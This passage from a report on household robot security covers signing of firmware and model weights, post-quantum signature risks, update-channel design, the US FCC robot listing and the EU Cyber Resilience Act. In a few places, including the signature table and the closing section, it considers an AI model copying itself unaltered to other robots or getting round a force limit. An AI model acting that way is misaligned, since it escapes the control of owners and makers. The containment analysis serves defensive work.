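A device's firmware signature covers its AI model if the maker stores the model's weights in the signed firmware image. Altering the weights then makes the signature check fail. A maker may instead keep these large files in ordinary storage so that it can update the model separately, and verified boot may not check them there.

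Hashing a 3.5 GB model takes seven seconds at 500 megabytes a second, so size is not a serious obstacle to checking weights. A device can avoid that wait by using a tree of hashes. The maker divides the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks, hashes each block, and repeatedly hashes the results in groups of 128. Three rounds reduce about 850,000 block hashes to one, and the maker signs only that one. The device can then check each block as it reads it.

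The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing AI models in 2025. The publisher hashes the model's files, including its weights and settings, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest, supplying the signature as a separate file. Anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the hashes and check them against the signed list. Publishers can sign with an ordinary key, a certificate or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity and records it in a public log.

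The specification provides a common way to sign and check models, but the robot's maker has to build the check into the robot. The program that loads the model must reject weights without an acceptable signature, and verified boot must protect that program. If a developer adapts Google's On-Device model to a new task by changing its weights, the old signature no longer matches, and the developer has to sign the new weights with a key that the robot accepts. A robot that kept learning at home would need to sign its own changes, which would remove much of the protection that signing provides.

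| What happens | Does a firmware signature stop it? | Does a model signature stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the stored operating system | Yes, at the next start, if verified boot covers it | No |
| An intruder swaps the weights | Only if the signed image includes them | Yes, if the robot checks before loading |
| An intruder edits a chatbot's stored memories, as with the Eiliko | No | No |
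| The genuine model misjudges a scene | No | No |
| The genuine model copies itself unaltered to another robot | No | No |

If a model copies itself without changes, the copy's signature is still valid. Another robot would accept the copy unless the robot also checked whether that model had permission to run there.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Signatures also fail if someone can calculate a private key from the public one. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that the NSA did not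 name the companies or any affected algorithm. The NSA and two other government bodies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, but they withheld their methods. Nobody had shared the discovery with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, but it understood that there had been a substantial advance against at least one widely used public-key system, one that did not need a quantum computer.

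On 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authority keys that use ECDSA P-256, a common signature algorithm. This suggests that the weaknesses may be in P-256, but Chrome's announcement does not mention the discoveries. Officials have not said publicly whether the weaknesses would let anyone forge firmware signatures.

If they did, the result would resemble PKfail, except that the attacker wouldn't need a leaked key. Robots that check signatures have to contain the public key, so an attacker could extract it from one unit, calculate the private key and sign software for every robot that accepted that key. The attacker would still need a way to deliver the software, such as a compromised update server.

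Web companies can change their systems relatively quickly. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, brought its target for full post-quantum protection forward from 2029 to 2027. A robot, by contrast, may stay in use for ten years with a public key in its fuses and a ROM that can check only one kind of signature. Its maker can protect later updates by sending one that requires a new kind of signature, but the ROM would still accept the old kind at start-up, so someone who can write to the robot's storage could install forged firmware. The maker also has to send that update before anyone can forge the old signatures, because after that the robot could not distinguish the maker's update from an attacker's.

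New robots could avoid some of this by supporting two signature schemes from the start. Caliptra's certificates carry both an elliptic-curve signature and one made with ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard, so a forger would have to defeat both. The ML-DSA signature is 4,627 bytes and the elliptic-curve one is 96, a difference that hardly matters in a 500 MB update. However, the extra code and working memory may burden a small microcontroller.

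The newer signature schemes may eventually be broken too. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate scheme that had not yet been deployed. Claude later found a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, although The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that the standard remains secure against it. Makers of long-lived robots have good reason to design them so that they can accept a new key and a new algorithm later.

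### Locked out of one's own robot

Strict signing can stop owners from repairing their robots. When Embodied closed, owners of its Moxie robot could switch to a home server only because the company sent one last update. If a maker closes without sending such an update, and its robots accept only software it signed, even a skilled owner can't legitimately replace the software.

Signing can also block a change that would improve containment. Valetudo, free software that replaces the maker's cloud on some robot vacuums, lets owners run them entirely from the home network. To install it, owners generally have to get past the vacuum's protections. These protections also hinder researchers. Shark's weak boot protection helped tokay0 extract the certificate that exposed the faulty cloud permissions. Stronger protection would have made the certificate harder to steal, but the faulty permissions might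 have gone unnoticed for longer.

Still, others can exploit an owner's freedom to install software. A previous owner could leave spyware on a second-hand robot, and a misbehaving program could remove the lock if unlocking took only a software command. Requiring someone to press a switch inside the case would stop the program but not the previous owner, so the robot should also show clearly that someone has unlocked it.

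Some existing designs divide control between the manufacturer and the owner. UEFI lets a computer's owner install their own Platform Key, although the manufacturer usually supplies the key. Caliptra requires signatures from both the vendor and the owner, so a data-centre operator can block updates but can't run firmware that the vendor hasn't signed. Few households would want to manage a signing key for a device such as a robot vacuum.

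The objection applies strongly to a permanent lock that only the maker can open, but much less to signature checks in general. A maker could keep strict signing for the small controller that limits a robot's speed and force, and let owners replace the software that controls which room it cleans. The maker could also commit to providing a way to unlock the robot when support ends. A switch inside the case would be better than publishing the private signing key, because the switch unlocks only one robot, while a published key would let anyone sign software for every unit.

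## Control of updates: the US robot rule and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

A signature shows who issued an update, but the people who run the update channel decide which robots receive it, how soon, and whether their owners have a choice. The same channel carries security fixes and new model weights, and an intruder who takes control of it can send harmful software. Two laws began to affect these channels for robots in 2026. A US rule barred most new foreign-made robots from sale and would have stopped security updates to existing ones if the regulator hadn't waived part of it. An EU law will require manufacturers to provide security updates from December 2027.

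### From the build server to the robot

An update starts as source code or, for a new AI model, as a set of trained weights. A build server turns the code into a firmware file. The maker tests the file, signs it and puts it on an update server with a version number and a list of compatible robots. Each robot checks the server periodically. If it finds a newer version, it downloads the file, verifies the signature, installs the software, restarts and reports which version it now runs.

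An intruder who breaks in before the vendor signs an update doesn't need to steal the signing key. In 2020, intruders added malicious code to network-management software while the American company SolarWinds was building it. SolarWinds signed the result, and about 18,000 customers installed it. An intruder who breaks in after signing can succeed only if the devices don't check signatures properly. Aisuru's operators broke in at this later stage, at a server that distributed Totolink firmware.

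Makers can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages. Suppose a fault disables one robot in 500, and the maker sends the update to 1,000 robots before the other 99,000. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 fails is 1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, so the maker will probably notice. If the maker updated all 100,000 at once, the fault would disable about 200. A fault that affects one robot in 10,000 would still be missed about 90% of the time, because none of the first 1,000 would fail. Staged release also slows down a malicious update, but only if the intruder can't change the schedule.

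In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers everywhere at once instead of in stages, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many of the computers could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

A device that can return to its previous software avoids that. It keeps two copies of its system and installs the update over the one it isn't using. If the new version fails to start or to pass a basic check, the device restarts from the old one. Keeping two copies of a 3.5 GB model takes 7 GB of storage. Returning to the previous software also conflicts with the protection against old firmware, because a device that refuses old versions can't go back to one. The maker therefore has to wait until the new version is known to work before raising the minimum version,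 and in the meantime an intruder may be able to reinstall the old version with its known flaw.

An automatic check works well for detecting an update that stops a robot from starting. But a robot with a new model may start normally, pass every test and only misjudge a staircase three weeks later, by which time the maker has sent the model to the whole fleet.

### Dividing the signing between several keys

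If one key can approve any update, whoever steals it can send software to the whole fleet. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for update systems, divides signing among four roles with separate keys.

| Role | What it signs | Where the key usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role uses | Offline, often divided among several people |
| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of approved files | Often offline |
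| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current lists | Offline or on a server |
| Timestamp | A short-lived record of the newest snapshot | On a server |

The timestamp may expire after a day, so a robot that keeps receiving an expired one can detect that something is withholding updates. The snapshot keeps an intruder from combining an old list for one component with a new list for another. Someone who steals only the timestamp key can hide new updates from robots but can't make them install malicious software. Someone who steals only the targets key can't make them install it either, because a robot also requires a matching snapshot and timestamp.

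TUF can also require several signatures for one role. If a thief has a 10% chance of getting each of three keys, and a valid list needs two of them, the chance of getting enough keys is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. This assumes the thefts are independent, which they won't be if all three keys are in the same office.

A maker can give a team a signing key that works only for certain files. For example, the team that trains a robot's model could sign new weights but not firmware for the controller that limits the robot's force. If someone stole that key, the force limit would stay in place unless the model could change it some other way.

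Uptane adapts TUF to vehicles, which contain dozens of small computers from different suppliers. It uses two sources of signed information. The image repository lists all genuine software, and its most important keys stay offline. The director, a server that is always online, reads a signed report of what a car is running and chooses the software each computer should install. The car's main computer accepts a file only if its details match in both sources.

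An intruder who takes control of the director can therefore choose only among genuine files, though installing the wrong genuine file in a brake controller could still be dangerous. Some small components can't perform all the checks and verify only the director's list. The main computer does the remaining checks for them, so an intruder would need to control both that computer and the director's key to give them malicious software. A household robot with a separate motor controller could use the same arrangement.

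Neither TUF nor Uptane would have stopped the attack on SolarWinds, because the maker approved the malicious file itself.

### What the United States counts as a robot

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it treats as a national-security risk. Listed equipment can't receive the authorisation that nearly all electronic products need before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC had to make this addition because it must carry out such decisions by national-security agencies, according to its fact sheet (FCC, 2026).

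Wiley, a US law firm, sets out the definition in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). The device must be a mobile machine that can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground, at a distance from a human operator, in response to commands or sensor data. The device and any docking station must together weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg). It must have a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a component that can make a wired or wireless connection of at least 200 kilobits a second in either direction, and software that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote operation. The software can run on the robot or elsewhere, and AI model weights count as software.

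The speed threshold is a poor guide to how easily an outsider could control a robot. A robot limited to half that speed is outside the definition, even though a 10-kilobyte command would still reach it in under a second. A robot with no network hardware is also outside the definition, even if it runs a powerful model. The definition therefore gives makers a small reason to build robots that work offline. Owners can't take a robot outside the definition by switching off its Wi-Fi, because the definition depends on what the hardware can do.

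The definition excludes road vehicles, trains, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms. Drones have their own entry on the list. Cameras and television boxes, which made up most of the devices in recent botnets, aren't robots under this definition because they don't move.

The rule probably covers robot vacuums intentionally, although Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* suggested that their inclusion might have been inadvertent. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that the FCC has confirmed that robot vacuums and lawnmowers are covered if they meet the definition. One incident that the security agencies cited was the discovery that an outsider could reach thousands of robots in people's homes, which matches the DJI Romo case.

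The agencies' other examples were the remote-access service in Unitree's robot dogs and the Bluetooth flaw that could let an attack spread from one Unitree robot to another. According to the public notice from the FCC (2026), they concluded that foreign-made robots create supply-chain and cybersecurity risks. They also warned that hostile actors could use the robots' data for surveillance or "remotely commandeer the robots".

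### How a foreign-made robot can still reach buyers

The listing names no robot maker. It covers Unitree's new models because of where Unitree makes them. An American company's robot can also be covered, because the rule counts a robot as foreign-produced unless it meets the government's "Buy American" standard. According to K&L Gates, the standard currently requires more than 65% of a robot's components by value to be US-made, and this threshold will rise in 2029.

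A maker whose robot does not meet the rule's requirements can ask the Department of War for a conditional approval. Wiley says the application must describe the company's ownership and supply chain and include a plan to start or expand manufacturing in the United States. K&L Gates interprets the process as based more on manufacturing commitments than on a technical security audit.

In September, the FCC (2026) announced the first approvals for robots, which went to four lawnmowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna. The notice says that the department reviewed the company's submission but doesn't describe a security test. By then, 21 router companies had approvals, though routers had been on the list four months longer than robots. Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026) points out that the decision covers only these products, so it doesn't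 guarantee anything for makers of robot vacuums.

Models the regulator had already authorised can stay on sale. The fact sheet says people can also keep using robots they own, and that the listing doesn't affect federal agencies' purchases. A shop can therefore keep selling a 2025 robot while the maker's improved 2027 model waits for approval.

Changes to the hardware of an older model need a separate waiver. Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the regulator granted the first such waiver for a robot in October. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that Intel received it for foreign-made robots in its factories.

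### The update ban that the regulator waived

The listing would also have blocked security updates to robots that people already owned. Under US rules, a manufacturer can make certain "permissive changes" to an authorised product without applying for a new authorisation. Class I changes don't worsen the characteristics that the manufacturer reported at certification, and they usually require no filing. Class II changes require the manufacturer to submit information and test results. Both classes can include new software and firmware.

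In October 2025, the regulator barred equipment on the Covered List from using this procedure. At the time, most entries on the list applied to particular companies. Once the regulator began to list whole categories, devices it had authorised years earlier also became covered, and their makers lost the right to change the software. Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* describes how a rule meant to improve security could leave devices with flaws that nobody was allowed to fix.

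The FCC responded by suspending the ban for one category after another. Its *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) gives most of the dates.

| Foreign-made devices | Added to the list | First waiver | Updates first allowed until at least | Updates now allowed until at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 22 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
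| Routers | 23 March 2026 | 23 March 2026 | 1 March 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Robots | 28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 |

The FCC issued waivers for routers and robots on the day of their listing, but drone makers went 30 days without one. On 8 May 2026, it extended the drone and router waivers to 2029 and widened them to include Class II changes. Ars Technica's *After banning foreign routers, FCC says existing ones can get updates* (2026) reports that the router waiver may eventually become permanent. The router waiver also matters for robots because owners usually depend on the router to isolate them.

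The waiver covers software that "mitigates harm" to consumers, including security patches and updates that keep a robot working with newer operating systems. It doesn't clearly cover an update that gives the robot new abilities. If a maker replaced a vacuum's navigation model with one that could also open doors, the regulator might have to decide whether this was maintenance or a new function.

A waiver permits a maker to send updates but does not require it to. Someone who bought a foreign-made robot on the day of the listing could count on repairs being legal for about two years and five months, but the maker could stop supplying them at any time.

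### Does a robot's origin tell you who controls it?

Brendan Carr, the regulator's chairman, defended the listing as a way to secure the country's critical supply chains. There is also a good cybersecurity argument for it. The maker can replace a robot's software after a laboratory has tested it, so if a foreign government can compel the maker to cooperate, no test before sale can rule out a harmful update. Every robot with remote updates lets its maker replace the software this way, so the concern doesn't depend on unknown flaws.

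The "Buy American" standard, however, depends on the cost of physical parts, not on who writes the software, who holds the signing keys or where the update servers are. A robot with enough American parts could get its updates from a company in any country and stay off the list, unless another rule applied to that company. The regulator has begun to reject products with certain chips from companies named on the list, such as Huawei, but Wiley says this restriction doesn't cover components from every foreign producer.

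The listing also sets no technical standard for domestic robots. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, an American robot, accepted commands without a login, and the listing wouldn't require its maker to add one if the robot met the 65% threshold. The United States is developing a security label for connected products, the Cyber Trust Mark, but it is voluntary.

Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says that the rule's wording is neutral between countries but that it is widely understood to target China. The rule could have a large effect on trade. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60% to 70% year on year after DJI's listing. If fewer new Chinese robots were sold, fewer homes would be within reach of a Chinese maker's update channel, which is what supporters want. Buyers would also have less choice, and older designs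 may stay on sale for longer.

Researchers worry specifically about import limits. They can currently import up to 4,000 unauthorised devices for research and development, and the regulator has proposed cutting this to 40 for equipment on the list. Forty robots would be plenty for most security tests, since tokay0 needed only two Shark vacuums. The limit could be much more restrictive for a university studying how a large group of robots behaves, or for a company developing its own software on foreign hardware.

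The same proposal might require makers to disclose lists of the hardware and software components in their products, according to K&L Gates. This would help with containment because, when researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, the lists can show which robots contain it.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, sets rules for how makers design and maintain products, wherever they build them. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It excludes road vehicles and medical devices, which are regulated separately, so it wouldn't apply to the buses that Ruter tested.

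The Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a product includes the remote data processing that the product needs to do its job. A robot vacuum's cloud service is therefore part of the product if the maker designed it or had it designed. This matters because the faults that exposed the Romo and Shark fleets were on servers, which a test of the vacuum alone would not cover.

From 11 December 2027, makers must sell their products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. They must also protect commands and software against unauthorised changes, keep a list of software components and have a secure way to distribute updates. Where applicable, automatic security updates must be on by default, and users must have an easy way to opt out (Annex I, copy from Springlex, 2024).

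Automatic installation fixes known flaws sooner, but it also lets an attacker who takes over the update channel reach more robots before anyone intervenes. The Act doesn't require TUF, Uptane, staged release or multiple signing keys. A maker could probably comply with a single well-protected key, and the technical standards now in preparation will influence how many makers do more than that.

The Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to provide security updates separately from updates that change functions, where technically feasible. The owner of a robot that runs an AI model could then accept a security fix for its Bluetooth software without accepting a new model. If a new model changes the robot's intended purpose or adds to its security risks, the update may count as a substantial modification, and the maker would have to assess the product again.

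Makers must supply free security updates for at least five years, unless they expect the product to be used for less time. A vacuum sold on 11 December 2027 would normally receive them until at least December 2032, nearly four years after the US waiver's guaranteed period ends. Each update must stay available for at least ten years, which would help someone who buys a used robot or keeps one offline.

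A required support period cannot ensure that a bankrupt manufacturer keeps writing patches. If a manufacturer is closing and can't meet its obligations, the Act requires it to warn users and the authorities before it closes. Owners of Embodied's Moxie robot were warned, but they still needed a final update from the company to keep their robots working.

### Reporting a flaw within 24 hours

The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the Act's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw or that a severe security incident has occurred, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month for an incident.

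The reporting duty also covers robots sold before September 2026. Reports go to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and to a national response team. According to Stanislavova (2026), in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, makers are also expected to inform affected users, but they needn't report exploitation they knew about before the duty began.

It is less certain that the reporting duty would have helped in the known robot vacuum cases. Under the Act, a flaw counts as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. Without such evidence for the Shark flaw, SharkNinja might have had nothing to report during the 141 days before the repair.

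The duties that begin in 2027 would fit that case better. Makers will have to fix flaws without delay, though the law sets no number of days. They will also need a policy for handling reports from researchers and an address for receiving them. If Hypershell sold its exoskeletons in the EU, its reply that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to handle them.

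Before the Act passed, dozens of security experts objected that it would give governments details of unrepaired flaws, which spies could use or thieves could steal. This is a reasonable concern, especially when a repair takes months. The European Commission says that a national team can delay sharing a report with its counterparts in exceptional cases, and in December 2025 it adopted more detailed conditions for such delays. A delay means fewer people see the report, but the team that first received it and usually ENISA still know about the flaw.

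Makers that break the Act's main requirements can be fined up to €15 million, or up to 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €600 million. Authorities can also take a product off the market, which may worry a small maker more than a fine.

### Standards that are running late

The 2026 changes have not moved the Act's own deadlines. In July, the Commission proposed giving the bodies that write the supporting standards two more months for work due that year, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). The first of these standards appeared on 18 November, less than 13 months before the main duties begin, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

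The delay matters because the Act sets general goals. If it requires "appropriate" protection, a robot maker has to decide whether that means one signing key or four, and standards can be more specific. Most makers will be able to assess their own products, though Stanislavova names firewalls and smart cards among the higher-risk products that need an independent check. A robot vacuum would probably be self-assessed, so someone like tokay0 might still be the first outsider to examine its cloud permissions.

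The US and EU rules differ most in how they treat older designs and updates.

| | US listing | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Place of production | Security of the product and its maintenance |
| New robots that meet the "Buy American" standard | Not covered | Covered |
| New units of an older design | Allowed if the model was already authorised | Must comply from 11 December 2027 |
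| Robots already sold | Owners can keep using them | Reporting applies, but most other duties don't |
| Security updates | Permitted until at least 1 January 2029 | Required, usually for at least five years |
| Maker's cloud service | No security requirements | Covered if the product needs it |

A single robot could be subject to both the US rule and the EU act. Unitree could give a new humanoid separate keys, signed updates and ten years of support, and so comply fully with the EU act, but it would still need the Department of War's approval to sell the robot in the United States. An American maker whose robot met the "Buy American" standard could sell it in the United States without any of these features, but would have to add at least some of them before exporting it to Europe.

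### When nobody has attacked the robot

Both laws mainly address threats from outsiders. The US agencies were concerned about spying, remote takeover and dependence on foreign suppliers. The US listing does little to prevent accidents caused by a robot's own model, such as knocking over a pan of hot oil, because it doesn't cover American-made robots and a listed robot's place of production is unlikely to be the cause of such an accident.

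The Cyber Resilience Act comes somewhat closer to containment, because some of its requirements limit a robot's reach regardless of why it misbehaves. Makers must reduce unnecessary points of access, collect only the data a product needs, and minimise how much it can disrupt other devices' services. A robot vacuum that can send commands only to its own dock is safer whether an intruder or a faulty model is in control. But the Act treats these as security measures, and its assessments don't cover whether a model will follow instructions or recognise a child on the stairs.

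Other EU laws address more of this. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, the AI Act will require those systems to allow human oversight and to withstand errors and attacks. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* describes a provision, applicable since 2 August 2026, that links the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement to compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act. Many home robots probably won't count as high-risk. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires control systems to keep certain autonomous machines within their defined task and movement space, which is close to a legal definition of physical containment, but it exempts many household appliances.

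Product-safety rules can also apply after a machine has caused harm or proved dangerous. Like Waymo's recall in the United States, they don't depend on finding an attacker. They work best for visible dangers, such as a collision or a fire.

A model that used a robot's connections to copy itself to a neighbour's robot might not injure anyone or damage anything. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an incident can still count as severe if it could lead to malicious code running on a user's network. But the copied model would be the maker's own software with a valid signature, so a regulator would first have to decide whether it was malicious code.
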